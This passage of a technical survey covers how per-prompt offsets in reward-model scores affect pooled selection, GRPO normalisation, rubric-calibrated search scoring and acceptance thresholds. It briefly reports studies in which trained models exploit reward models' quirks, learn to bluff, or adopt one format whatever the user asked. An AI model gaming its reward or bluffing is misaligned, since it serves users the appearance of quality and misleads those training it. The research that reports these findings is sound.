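| Tulu-3-8B-RM | 0.38 | 2.76 | 3.15 | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.28 | 2.84 | 3.30 | −0.13 |
| URM-8B | 0.31 | 2.79 | 3.27 | −0.15 |
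| DPA-Mistral-7B | 0.23 | 2.92 | 3.21 | −0.07 |

All six losses were statistically clear. The average response in the pool had a rating of 2.83, so for four of the models the promoted responses were worse than random picks. The promoted responses had scored well compared with the references for their prompts, but those prompts had poor responses overall. Centering selected 29 to 102 fewer responses from the third of prompts with the best-rated responses and 28 to 91 more from the third with the worst. The losses appeared at every retention rate from 10 to 70 percent and were largest at 10 percent for five of the six models.

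The first three models in the table learned from pairwise preferences, which leave each query's offset unconstrained, and the last three learned from ratings. The two largest losses from centering are both in the first group, even though one might expect centering to help those models, or at least to hurt them less. The six models also differ in their data and base networks, so this comparison can't show that preference training causes larger losses. It does show that a query's score level can be useful even when the training objective doesn't constrain it.

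A training experiment by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski supports this. They trained three versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer2. One learned the correct mean rating for each pair of responses, one learned means shuffled between pairs, and one learned only the difference within each pair. On HelpSteer, centering lowered the quality of the selected responses by 0.16 points for the version that learned only differences, 0.14 for the version with correct means, and 0.07 for the version with shuffled means. The last drop was probably smaller because that version's levels contained less information.

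WildReward, which is designed for comparability, lost 0.165 points. Of the judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 lost 0.10 and Claude Haiku 5.5 lost 0.21. Each judge's score was the mean of ten sampled ratings.

The results were similar on two other datasets. RoSE has news articles, summaries of them by eight systems, and a measure of how much of the important content each summary covers. Centering lowered mean coverage in the selection for five of the six reward models, by up to 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, though for Tulu-3 the drop could be chance. For the sixth, ArmoRM, coverage rose by 0.003, which could also be chance. On IFEval, the share of selected responses that passed the instruction check fell by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models. IFEval is a hard test for centering because many of its prompts have only passing responses. Centering selects fewer of these responses and replaces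 some of them with responses to prompts where every response fails.

### References, siblings and fitted weights

The mean score of the references depends on both the reward model's offset and how well the model that wrote them handles the prompt. If that model fails on the same prompts as the systems that wrote the candidates, subtracting the mean removes a real difference in quality.

The loss depended on the choice of references. Using only the six Qwen responses increased the loss by 0.03 to 0.09 points compared with using all twelve, while using only the six Llama responses changed the result by −0.035 to +0.044. Six responses from a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, gave the smallest losses, from 0.02 to 0.26. On RoSE, centering on summaries from the dataset's own systems caused a larger loss than centering on newly generated ones for every reward model. The dataset's summaries are probably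 closer to the candidates and so share more of their quality.

Centering on siblings also lowered quality on HelpSteer. The loss was 0.19 to 0.30 points when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted the score of one sibling, 0.14 to 0.23 with the mean of two, and 0.14 to 0.21 with the mean of three. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of siblings leaves a loss of 0.10 to 0.17, so noise in the baseline explains part of the loss, but most of it would probably remain with a perfect estimate of the mean. Shrinking the reference means toward the overall mean hardly helped either. The shrinkage formula depends only on how precisely the means are estimated, not on whether they reflect quality. Twelve references give precise estimates, so the formula kept 96 to 98 percent of each mean's distance from the overall mean.

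The team also searched for the best λ directly, trying values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on half the prompts and testing the choice on the other half. The best value was 0 in eleven of twelve cases, and 0.1 for Tulu-3 on one half. This search excluded negative values of λ, but fitting b_W and b_B by regression allows them. Sorting by the fitted formula changed selected quality by −0.011 to +0.018 points compared with raw scores, which is no clear gain. Predicting the probability of a rating of at least 2 did no better, nor did adding a correction based on the prompt's text. The largest gain from any fitted method was 0.024, which could easily be chance.

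For these models and ratings, λ is close to zero, so a point of mean score is worth about as much as a point of difference within a prompt. For the two Skywork models, sorting by the reference mean alone selected better responses than sorting by the centered score (3.05 against 2.94, and 3.15 against 2.95).

### Removing a learned prompt bias

*Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also supports subtracting. While training chatbots for commercial products, the researchers noticed that the chatbots came to favour one format, whatever the user had asked for. They attribute this to offsets that affect comparisons between responses.

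The preference loss leaves offsets free, so prompts that ask for an academic paper may end up with a higher offset than prompts that ask for a short brief. The reward model takes the prompt and response as one text, and its training data mostly pairs papers with requests for papers and briefs with requests for briefs, so it may learn to associate the high offset with the paper format. If so, when the chatbot eventually writes a paper in reply to a request for a brief during reinforcement learning, the paper gets the high offset and scores above a proper brief. The chatbot then learns to write papers in reply to both kinds of prompt.

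By this point the extra amount is no longer an offset in the strict sense, because it differs between two responses to the same prompt. Subtracting one number per prompt can't repair that. The proposed method, Prompt Bias Calibration, subtracts such a number, but it also changes how the reward model learns. The network gets a second output C, which it computes from the prompt before it reads the response, and the loss gets the penalty

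(r⁺ − C)² + (r⁻ − C)² = 2 · (r̄ − C)² + (r⁺ − r⁻)²/2

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and the rejected response and r̄ is their mean. Adding the same amount to both scores and to C changes nothing, so the level stays free. But the first term is only small if the prompt alone predicts the mean score, which discourages levels that depend on the format of the response. The second term shrinks the gap between the two scores. After training, the method subtracts C from every score before using it as a reward.

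In one example, a user asks for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. The ordinary reward model ranked a technical article first, at −3.01, and an advertisement second, at −3.15. The calibrated model ranked the advertisement first, at −4.19, with the article at −5.76. Both texts answer the same prompt, so the subtraction shifts their scores equally and can't change their order. The new order must come from the changed training.

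Wang, Shi and colleagues then trained Llama-2-7B with each reward model. Compared with ordinary training, the calibrated reward raised the score on the reading test DROP from 29.5 to 31.6 and on TruthfulQA from 36.6 to 38.5. It made no difference on the knowledge test MMLU, and on the reasoning test BIG-Bench Hard the score fell from 31.7 to 31.0. On MT-Bench, which grades conversations, the average fell from 3.09 to 2.98. The reward model's accuracy at ranking ordinary chat responses also fell, from 89.7 to 74.0 percent.

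A combined method that also removes the effect of response length did much better, scoring 45.9 on MMLU against 43.8 for ordinary training, and 3.67 on MT-Bench. But it changes several things at once, so the improvement is weak evidence that subtracting a prompt's level helps. The case for the leaking format bias is plausible, but the evidence that prompt calibration alone produces a better chatbot is mixed.

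### Why policy training can subtract the mean

Subtracting the mean is better justified in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common way to train language models on mathematics and code. The model being trained, called the policy, writes a group of G responses to each prompt, and a checker or reward model scores them. Each response's *advantage* is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

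The average update for a prompt is the expected value of the reward times the gradient of log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the policy's probability of response y. If we subtract a baseline b that doesn't depend on the response, the average update changes by

b · Σ_y π(y|x) · ∇ log π(y|x) = b · ∇ Σ_y π(y|x) = b · ∇ 1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so pushing all responses up by the same amount has no effect on average. The baseline only reduces the noise in the update. An offset in the reward drops out in the same way.

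The group mean isn't quite such a baseline, because it includes the response's own reward. But Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, point out that subtracting the mean of a group of G responses gives the leave-one-out advantage times (G − 1)/G, a constant that the learning rate can absorb. If one of eight responses gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, its reward minus the group mean is 0.875, and its leave-one-out advantage is 1.

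*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) seems to contradict this. It considers only groups that contain both right and wrong responses, since unanimous groups produce no update. Any mixed group of eight has a mean reward of at least 0.125, even for a prompt that the policy solves 2 percent of the time, so the baseline is too high for hard prompts. The two results are compatible because Bay and Yearick average over all groups, and unanimous groups should count in that average as zero updates. The bias matters for methods that replace unanimous groups with new samples. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias but doesn't remove it.

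### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

The division, however, changes how much each prompt counts. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, called this a difficulty bias. When nearly all responses to a prompt are right or nearly all are wrong, the standard deviation is small, and dividing by it gives the prompt more weight. They proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out both the division and a correction for response length. Because it makes both changes, its good results, such as 43.3 percent on the AIME 2024 competition problems with a 7-billion-parameter model, don't show the effect of removing the division alone.

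For right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick work out the effect exactly. If k of G responses are correct, the standard deviation is

σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

and the update for the prompt is a direction, from the wrong responses toward the right ones, times σ² without the division or σ with it. In a group of eight, σ is 0.50 with four correct responses and 0.33 with one. Without the division, the lopsided group therefore gets 44 percent of the weight of the even group, and with it 66 percent.

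For large groups, the division changes the training objective from the average of p, the probability that the policy solves a prompt, to the average of 2 · arcsin(√p). The slope of this function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 4.6 at p = 0.05 or 0.95. The same improvement in p therefore counts more than twice as much on a very hard or very easy prompt as on a medium one.

How much this matters depends on the prompts. Big-Math contains 215,608 problems with known success rates for one language model. With very large groups, the division would raise the share of the update that goes to problems solved less than 10 or more than 90 percent of the time from 13.9 to 24.7 percent. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3 to 17.0 percent, because the answers to such prompts are often all right or all wrong. Even so, the hardest quarter of the simulated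 prompts reached a success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it, so someone who cares most about hard problems may want to keep the division.

In actual training, too, how often a prompt yields an update can matter more than how the update is scaled. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that seemingly unlearnable prompts contributed to only 2.1 updates per run on average, compared with 5.3 for easy prompts. When they did contribute, the division gave them a factor about 17 percent larger than for easy prompts.

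### Experiments with and without the division

When rewards come from a reliable checker, leaving out the division by the standard deviation makes little difference. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral AI's report on a reasoning model, compared dividing by each group's standard deviation, dividing by that of a larger batch, and not dividing, and found no significant difference. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) made the same comparison and chose the batch version as marginally better. A batch-wide standard deviation divides all prompts in the batch by the same number, so it changes the step size but not the prompts' relative weights. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model trained on school mathematics reached 52.9 and 54.4 percent in two runs of Dr. GRPO, compared with 52.6 percent for standard GRPO. The average gain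 is smaller than the difference between the two runs.

The results change when the rewards are graded and noisy. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trained a chatbot with a Bradley-Terry reward model, and leaving out the division improved both the quality and the variety of its responses. Leaving it out had little effect when the rewards were sparse and free of noise. The paper's explanation also applies to z-scores in a pool. If a reward is a true value plus noise, and the true values for a prompt are close together, the differences between rewards are mostly noise, and dividing by the spread scales them up to a full-sized update.

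*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this with two groups of rewards, one of 0, 0.5 and 1 and the other of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Both groups have the same z-scores, although the best response is far better than the worst in the first group and barely better in the second. Training without dividing by the standard deviation improved faster and reached higher rewards. That version also multiplied all advantages by 6, so larger steps may explain part of the faster improvement.

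The same problem occurs in image generation. According to *Pref-GRPO* (2025), reward models give nearly identical scores to similar images for one prompt, and the division magnifies the small differences until the image model learns to exploit the reward model's quirks. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that leaving out the division made training more stable when rewards were tightly clustered and made no real difference when they were spread out. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) found that leaving it out raised results by 0.06 on average. In *Save the Good Prefix* (2026), where different parts of one response can have different advantages, the spread across responses could become tiny, and dividing by it could hurt performance.

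The division can also undo a developer's choice of weights. If the reward includes a small bonus and every response in a group fails the main task, only the bonus differs between responses. The division then cancels the bonus's coefficient, so a small coefficient produces the same advantages as a large one. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports this for agents that earned a bonus for good predictions. Changing the coefficient over a tenfold range had no systematic effect on the size of the advantages, and training collapsed in every run.

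*Honesty Is a Race* (2026), which studies when training teaches a model to bluff, describes a similar case. If attempting an answer earns only slightly more reward than not attempting one, and all the attempts in a group are valid, the rewards differ only by that small amount. Dividing by the group's standard deviation turns this difference into a large push toward attempting. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with just two responses per prompt, the division preserves only the sign of the difference.

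Rescaling each group separately can be right if the differences in spread are artefacts. *Dr. MAS* (2026) trained teams of language-model agents with different roles on search tasks. Normalizing all agents' rewards with one mean and standard deviation worked poorly. Using a separate mean for each agent helped, using a separate standard deviation helped more, and using both worked best. The agents' rewards differed in spread because of their roles, so a shared scale gave some agents unjustifiably larger updates than others.

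### Two different goals

Subtracting each prompt's mean reward can be harmless in GRPO but lower the ratings of responses selected from a pool by up to a third of a point on HelpSteer. Policy training can only make some responses to a given prompt more likely than others, so the prompt's mean reward isn't useful for training. Pooled selection also chooses between prompts, so the subtraction removes useful information whenever the mean reflects real quality.

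Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show both sides with the same six reward models. They correlated the models' scores with the human ratings across the HelpSteer pool, with and without sibling centering of the scores and of the ratings.

| | Correlation with raw ratings | Correlation with centered ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.39 to 0.54 | 0.22 to 0.31 |
| Centered scores | 0.31 to 0.40 | 0.42 to 0.56 |

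Raw scores better predict how good a response is, while centered scores better predict how much it beats the other responses to its prompt. Selection on HelpSteer2, where each prompt has two responses, shows the same difference. Of the top 30 percent of responses by each model's raw scores, 21 to 27 percent had a lower rating than the other response to the same prompt. Centering cut this to 10 to 18 percent, but it also lowered the mean rating of the selected responses for all six models, by 0.01 to 0.24 points.

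Centering hurt on HelpSteer2, even though mean ratings hardly differ between prompts there, because the only available baseline was a single sibling response, which gives a very noisy estimate of the mean. A response can also get a high centered score just because its sibling was terrible.

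## Building one scale for all queries

Subtracting means, dividing by spreads and replacing scores with ranks all remove information. If a scorer's raw levels are too unreliable to pool, we can remove them, but we still need to know which queries have the better candidates. That information has to come from an *anchor*, something the queries share. If only the offsets are in doubt, one candidate of known quality per query is enough, since its score minus its quality is the offset. If the scales are also in doubt, we need at least two candidates of different known quality per query, because it takes two points to determine a line.

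### Five questions for every document

Rubric-Calibrated Preferences, which Schmidt and colleagues proposed for document search in September 2026, uses a short list of questions as its anchor. It needs a capable language model as a judge, but no human labels.

The first step is a tournament within each query. On NanoBEIR, each query has about 150 candidate documents. The judge scores ten at a time, each from −5 to +5. The method keeps only the score differences within a batch, treats a difference of d as a preference of strength σ(d), and fits Bradley-Terry scores to the preferences from 216 batches per query. These scores separate even similar documents, but they average zero for every query, so they don't show whether a query has good documents or bad ones.

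In the second step, the judge answers five yes/no questions, called *criteria*, about each document on its own. Each document comes up about seven times. The criteria are the same for all queries and range from easy (is the document on the right topic?) to hard (does it treat the topic in depth?).

The third step combines the two using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. It places test-takers on one ability scale by their answers to shared questions, allowing for how hard each question is. Here the documents take the test. The probability that document i for query j passes criterion c is

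P(pass) = σ( γ_c · (τ_j · s_ij + α_j − β_c) )

where s_ij is the document's tournament score. The query-level scale τ_j and the offset α_j turn it into an ability, τ_j · s_ij + α_j. The difficulty β_c is the ability at which a document passes the criterion half the time, and the discrimination γ_c sets how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability. Each query has its own τ and α, but all queries share β and γ, which ties them together.

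Suppose document D1 has a tournament score of 5 for a query with scale 1 and offset −5, and document D2 has a score of 4 for another query with scale 2 and offset −6. D1's ability is 1 · 5 − 5 = 0, and D2's is 2 · 4 − 6 = 2. The scales and offsets are invented, but the difficulties and discriminations in the table were fitted on NanoBEIR.

| Criterion | Difficulty | Discrimination | D1 passes | D2 passes |
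|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is on the query's topic | −2.57 | 1.17 | 0.953 | 0.995 |
| Contains specific, useful information | −2.00 | 1.05 | 0.891 | 0.985 |
| Discusses the particular entity or detail | −0.25 | 0.94 | 0.558 | 0.892 |
| Directly answers the question | 0.71 | 1.16 | 0.305 | 0.817 |
| Treats the topic in depth | 4.12 | 0.69 | 0.055 | 0.188 |

The final score is the average of these probabilities, weighted by discrimination. D2 scores 0.82 and D1 scores 0.59, although D2 has the lower tournament score.

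A query's scale and offset can be estimated from the tournament scores at which its documents meet each criterion half the time. For the first query, documents with a score of 2.43 are on topic half the time, and those with a score of 5.71 directly answer the question half the time. For the second query, the corresponding scores are about 1.72 and 3.36. The two criteria's difficulties are 3.28 apart on the shared scale, so the first query's scale is 3.28/3.28 = 1 and the second's is 3.28/1.64 = 2. Either point then gives the query's offset. In practice, the method fits all the queries and criteria at once.

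We could skip the tournament and score each document by the share of criteria it passes. Those scores would be on a common scale, but a coarse one. If the judge answered each question once and every document that passed a hard criterion also passed the easier ones, there would be only six possible scores, so at least 25 of 150 documents would share the same score.

### How much the shared scale helps

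Schmidt and colleagues had 46 paid annotators grade 2,268 documents without seeing any scores or benchmark labels. Calibration raised the rank correlation between queries' mean scores and their mean human grades from 0.538 to 0.795. Since calibration can't reorder a query's documents, the whole improvement comes from placing queries better relative to each other.

The results for single documents, pooled over queries, can be compared with z-scores. NanoBEIR covers general search, BRIGHT has questions that need reasoning, and ViDoRe v3 has pages from business, government and educational documents.

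| Score | NanoBEIR | BRIGHT | ViDoRe v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament score | 0.641 | 0.681 | 0.693 |
| Tournament score as a z-score | 0.515 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| Calibrated score | 0.830 | 0.753 | 0.760 |

The figures are rank correlations with the mean human grade. The z-scores do worst on all three suites, so forcing every query to have the same spread made the documents harder to compare. The plain tournament scores do fairly well, even though they don't show how good a query's documents are overall. One likely reason is that most of the 150 documents for any query are irrelevant, so the average document is about equally bad for every query and works as a rough anchor. A pool of four chatbot responses lacks this anchor, because the average response can be good for one query and bad for another.

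The paper compares its calibrated scores with the benchmark's own relevance labels. A randomly chosen useful document gets a higher calibrated score than a randomly chosen document that isn't useful with probability 0.910, against 0.651 for the labels. Most of this gap doesn't come from calibration. The labels are mostly binary and often give both documents the same value, and the uncalibrated tournament scores already reach 0.83 to 0.86, depending on the suite. Calibration raises this to between 0.88 and 0.94.

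The gains were smaller on two older collections of web passages graded by assessors at NIST, the US standards institute. Calibration raised the pooled correlation by 0.031 in one, which could be chance, and by 0.054 in the other. Little of the correlation came from differences between queries. When Schmidt and colleagues shuffled the calibrated scores within each query, which preserves each query's overall level but removes the ordering of its passages, the correlation fell to 0.13 and 0.17.

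The method is expensive for a filter. Judging about 287 passages per query in these older collections' pools cost $3.72 per query with a 27-billion-parameter judge. Using half the judgments cut this to $1.87 and barely changed the ranking of search systems. Scores are comparable only within one fit, so adding documents later requires judging them and fitting again, which can change the earlier scores.

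### If the criteria mean different things

All of this assumes that a criterion is equally hard for every query. Suppose the judge is stricter on one query, which raises all five difficulties by δ. Then

τ · s + α − (β_c + δ) = τ · s + (α − δ) − β_c

so the fit lowers the query's offset by δ and explains the answers just as well as before. Every document for that query now looks worse by δ. If δ is 2.5 for the second query in the example, D2's ability comes out at −0.5 and D2 drops below D1. No check on the judge's answers can reveal this kind of error, because the answers fit perfectly. We would need people to grade documents from both queries.

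If only one criterion changes, the error is smaller and shows up in the answers, which no longer fit the pattern of difficulties. For instance, the question about a particular entity makes little sense for a query that doesn't name one. If all five criteria are about equally informative, a shift of 1 in one of them moves the offset by roughly 0.2.

The criteria behave differently across collections. On NanoBEIR, treating the topic in depth is 3.41 units harder than directly answering the question, but on BRIGHT it is only 0.65 units harder. In the older web collections, naming the right entity is easier than giving useful information, the reverse of the intended order. Schmidt and colleagues also fitted the criteria on all datasets but one and applied them to the remaining one. On NanoBEIR, this predicted the judge's answers with 60.6 percent lower logarithmic loss than using each criterion's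 average pass rate. That is encouraging, but the test fits a new offset for every held-out query, which would absorb a uniform shift in difficulty. The human grades are better evidence that such shifts are limited, although the annotators' questions were designed to resemble the criteria.

The list of criteria can also be incomplete. HotpotQA, one of the NanoBEIR datasets, has questions that need facts from two documents. Because the judge assesses each document alone, a second document about the first fact can outscore the only document with the second fact. When language models from other families compared the method's top documents with the benchmark's labelled ones, they preferred the labelled ones in all eight HotpotQA cases they could decide.

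### Scoring against a reference answer

A simpler anchor is one reference answer per prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a score of this kind for training chatbots. Suppose we want a chatbot to produce the responses it already tends to give, but only the good ones. If π₀ is the starting policy, the target is

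π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · P(good | x, y)

By the formula behind DPO, training with a reward u and a penalty weight of 1 leads to π₀(y|x) · exp(u(x,y)), up to a constant. The two match if u is the logarithm of P(good | x, y). We now call a response good if a rater would prefer it to the reference answer y_ref. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of that, so

u(x,y) = log σ( r(x,y) − r(x,y_ref) )

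The offset c(x) cancels in the difference. If it didn't, an arbitrary constant would determine how strongly training acts on the prompt, because the log-sigmoid isn't linear. For example, if two responses to one prompt score 1 and 0, their transformed scores are 0.38 apart without the reference. An offset that adds 5 to both scores shrinks this gap to 0.004, and one that subtracts 5 widens it to 0.99.

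The transformation mainly changes how much a further improvement counts. Suppose one response beats the reference 99 percent of the time and another 99.9 percent. Training on raw scores makes the second response ten times as likely, relative to the first, as it was under the starting policy. Training on log-sigmoid scores makes it only 1.01 times as likely.

The log-sigmoid is the same increasing function for every candidate, so pooled selection keeps the same responses as it would after plain subtraction. It does matter when we add scores for several qualities. Suppose one response beats the references with probability 0.9 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another does so with probability 0.45 on helpfulness and 0.99 on harmlessness. The raw score differences add up to 4.39 for each response, but the first response has the higher total log-sigmoid score. If the two judgments are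 independent, it has a 0.81 chance of beating the references on both qualities, compared with 0.45 for the second.

Whether the centered scores are comparable depends on the references. If a score is quality plus an offset, r = q + c, then

r(x,y) − r(x,y_ref) = q(x,y) − q(x,y_ref)

Subtracting the reference's score therefore replaces the old offset with a new one, the negative of the reference's quality. If all references are equally good, the new offset is the same for every prompt and harmless. If they aren't, scores still can't be compared across prompts. Suppose the reference for an easy prompt has a quality of 2 and the reference for a hard prompt has a quality of −1. A response of quality 2.5 to the easy prompt scores 0.5, and a response of quality 0 to the hard prompt scores 1, so choosing the higher score from the pool selects the worse response.

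Wang and colleagues used two kinds of reference. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that," which should be about equally harmless after any prompt. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting policy and used the 85th percentile of their scores. This second reference varies with how well the policy handles each prompt, so a response's score depends on how it compares with the policy's other responses to that prompt. This suits training, where the aim is to improve on each prompt. For filtering a pool, it has the same weakness as reference centering on sampled responses, which lowered the quality of selections from HelpSteer.

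Their experiments tested only training. With rewards for both helpfulness and harmlessness, the transformed scores gave larger improvements than plain sums at every penalty strength they tried, as measured by a separate evaluator model.

We can use unequal references in a pool if we know how good they are. Someone rates each prompt's reference on a common scale, and we convert that rating to the score's units and add it back after the subtraction. This requires one rating per prompt, and any error in a rating becomes an offset shared by all of that prompt's scores. If the rating errors had a quarter of the variance of quality and the scores were otherwise perfect, keeping the top 30 percent would raise average quality by 1.04 standard deviations instead of 1.16. The scorer also has to be able to judge the references sensibly, which isn't certain for a canned reply such as the polite non-answer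 discussed earlier.

### Training on the right prompt means

With enough ratings, we can teach the scorer each prompt's level directly by using the prompt's mean rating as a training target, as in the HelpSteer experiment by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski. The experiment compared versions trained with the correct prompt means, with no target for the mean, and, as a control, with the mean rating of another, randomly assigned prompt. With the control, we can tell whether the extra loss term helps because of the information in it or for an unrelated reason, such as steadying the training.

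All versions learned from the same groups of four rated responses to 5,239 prompts. Each version ran with five random seeds at each of two model sizes, then kept the top 30 percent of the responses to 1,123 new prompts.

| Model size | Prompt means in training | Within-query accuracy | Mean rating of kept responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Correct | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| 1.7 billion | Permuted | 74.7% | 3.23 |
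| 1.7 billion | Omitted | 76.1% | 3.23 |
| 0.6 billion | Correct | 73.4% | 3.30 |
| 0.6 billion | Permuted | 73.7% | 3.18 |
| 0.6 billion | Omitted | 74.2% | 3.20 |

Using the correct means gave better selection than omitting or permuting them in all five seeds at each size, although omitting them gave the best within-query accuracy. Permuted means brought no benefit, so the gain depends on matching each mean to its own prompt. A network can't predict a random assignment for new prompts, so its best prediction is the overall average. Permuted targets therefore push all prompts toward the same level, somewhat like centering.

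Of the three versions trained on HelpSteer2 pairs, the one with correct means again selected best on the 378 HelpSteer prompts. At the larger size, the responses it kept had a mean rating of 3.22, against 3.14 for permuted means and 3.16 for omitted means. Correct means can help even though mean ratings in HelpSteer2 hardly differ between prompts, because the two responses in a particular pair can still both be good or both be bad, and the network learns which from the correct mean. The version with correct means also had the best within-query accuracy, at 68.1 percent, so part of its advantage may come from better ranking. That part of its advantage over permuted means looks small. It led by 0.08 points when selecting from the pool, but by only 0.02 points, which could be chance, when choosing the best of four responses to each prompt.

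A Bradley-Terry model in the same experiment had nearly the same within-query accuracy, 66.8 percent, but its selection had a mean rating of only 3.04. Another version, trained by regression with a target of 1 for the preferred response and 0 for the other, did no better, at 3.05. Regression does fix a level, but with these targets every pair has a mean of 0.5, so the network learns that all pairs are equally good. A loss that responds to offsets is useful only if its labels contain real differences in level. The regression version also had lower accuracy (62.9 percent), which partly explains its weaker selection.

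### Learning levels from users

Ratings are costly, so Peng and colleagues took their labels from ordinary conversations. People who use a chatbot often react to its last answer, by thanking it, asking a follow-up question or pointing out a mistake. A language model sorted such reactions from the public dataset WildChat into five levels of satisfaction. The team discarded the neutral level and trained WildReward on the remaining four, with about 186,000 examples. Its score is the expected level,

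R = 1 + P(level > 1) + P(level > 2) + P(level > 3)

which runs from 1 to 4. If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the score is 2.8.

A preference dataset only compares responses to the same prompt. Each example in this dataset has one response and its label, so the network has to learn almost entirely by comparing responses to different prompts. It still learned to rank responses to the same prompt. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 86.0 percent on RewardBench, below most of the preference-trained models in the comparison, but it beat all of them on the hard part of RM-Bench, with 69.7 percent.

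To test comparability, the team took 948 held-out responses with positive or negative reactions and measured how often a positive one scored higher than a negative one across the whole set. WildReward did clearly better than the reward models trained on preference pairs. But the test labels came from the same sorting procedure as the training labels, so WildReward had been trained to predict this kind of label. On HelpSteer, where people rated helpfulness directly, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found no such advantage. The 30 percent of responses that WildReward scored highest had a mean rating of 3.24, while the same mean for the other six models ranged from 3.20 to 3.33.

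User reactions may also mean different things for different prompts. Someone who asks for a rude joke and gets a refusal will complain, however appropriate the refusal was. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find such cases, and it corrected only 572 labels. With that step, a 4-billion-parameter version of the scorer preferred a proper refusal in 90.4 percent of the relevant test cases. Without it, the figure was 28.5 percent. So a few hundred labels at the wrong level can skew a scorer's results for a whole type of prompt. Less obvious differences, such as programmers being more critical than people who ask for recipes, would be harder to find and would become offsets in the scores.

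### Comparing responses to different prompts

A developer who prefers comparisons to ratings could also ask people to compare responses to different prompts. The Bradley-Terry model then gives

P(y₁ for x₁ preferred to y₂ for x₂) = σ( r(x₁,y₁) − r(x₂,y₂) )

where the two prompts' offsets no longer cancel. Enough such comparisons therefore determine the offsets relative to each other.

If each prompt had its own separate offset, the comparisons would have to link all prompts into one network, which takes at least 999 links for 1,000 prompts. A single comparison per link gives only a rough estimate of the difference between two offsets. When the two responses are about equally good, m comparisons estimate that difference with a standard error of about 2/√m. Sixteen comparisons give a standard error of 0.5, which is half the gap at which 73 percent of raters prefer the higher-scoring response.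 The errors also add up along a chain of prompts, so it is better to compare responses from every prompt with the same few anchor responses, which keeps any two prompts within two steps of each other. A neural network should need fewer comparisons, because it can apply what it learns about one prompt to similar ones.

It is unclear whether people can compare responses to different queries. "Which is better?" has no clear answer for a poem and a piece of tax advice, and raters may choose the topic they like. A more specific question, such as which response did more of what its user asked for, would at least give raters a common standard. But by that standard, an excellent answer to a trivial request beats a decent answer to a difficult one, and a developer may prefer the second for a training set.

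### Thresholds and average calibration

Search engines and filters often need scores with a fixed meaning, such as the probability that a user will find a document relevant. A common method is to collect labels and fit one increasing function from scores to probabilities. This makes a threshold easier to interpret, but it doesn't change the order of the pool, so it can't correct an offset between queries. Suppose a score of 2 means a 90 percent chance of relevance for queries about products and a 50 percent chance for queries about medicine. With equally many of each, the fitted function turns a score of 2 into the average, 70 percent, which is too low for the product queries and too high for the medical ones.

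The usual calibration test can miss poor predictions for individual queries. In their search experiments, Schmidt and colleagues compared their method with a simple logistic regression that ignored the queries and predicted each criterion from the tournament score alone. For the usual test, they grouped the predictions by size and measured the average gap between predicted and actual pass rates. On NanoBEIR, the gap was 0.007 for the simple regression and 0.017 for the full method. But the full method had lower squared error on 97.8 percent of the queries. Anyone who checks a threshold should therefore check it for separate groups of queries, not just over the whole pool.

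### Accepting the first response that is good enough

An acceptance threshold can also replace a fixed n in best-of-n sampling. The developer samples responses to a prompt until one scores above the threshold, which saves computation on prompts where good responses come early. Unlike ordinary best-of-n, this method is vulnerable to offsets.

Suppose quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every prompt, the scorer is exact apart from its offsets, and the threshold is 1.

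| Offset | Chance that a response passes | Average number of samples | Mean quality of the accepted response |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 50% | 2 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 16% | 6.3 | 1.53 |
| −1 | 2.3% | 44 | 2.37 |

All three prompts are equally hard, but the third uses 22 times as many samples as the first. Most systems limit the number of samples. With a limit of 16, the search finds no acceptable response to the third prompt 69 percent of the time, and a system that refuses to answer in such cases would refuse for no good reason.

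We could set a separate threshold for each prompt, such as the 85th percentile of the scores for its responses. Offsets then cancel, and every prompt needs about 6.7 samples on average. But the accepted response is only good relative to what the model usually produces for that prompt, so the threshold can't serve as a minimum standard.

### Moving a threshold to new data

As we saw, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's 30 percent thresholds from HelpSteer kept 46 to 60 percent of HelpSteer2 for five of six reward models. The table shows how good the kept responses were. It gives two values where the thresholds from the two halves of HelpSteer led to different results.

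| Reward model | Share of HelpSteer2 kept | Mean rating of kept responses | Kept responses rated below 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 46% and 49% | 3.34 and 3.32 | 4.0% and 4.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 33% and 32% | 3.39 | 3.5% and 3.6% |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | 49% and 50% | 3.25 | 6.7% and 6.6% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 54% and 57% | 3.29 | 4.5% and 4.4% |
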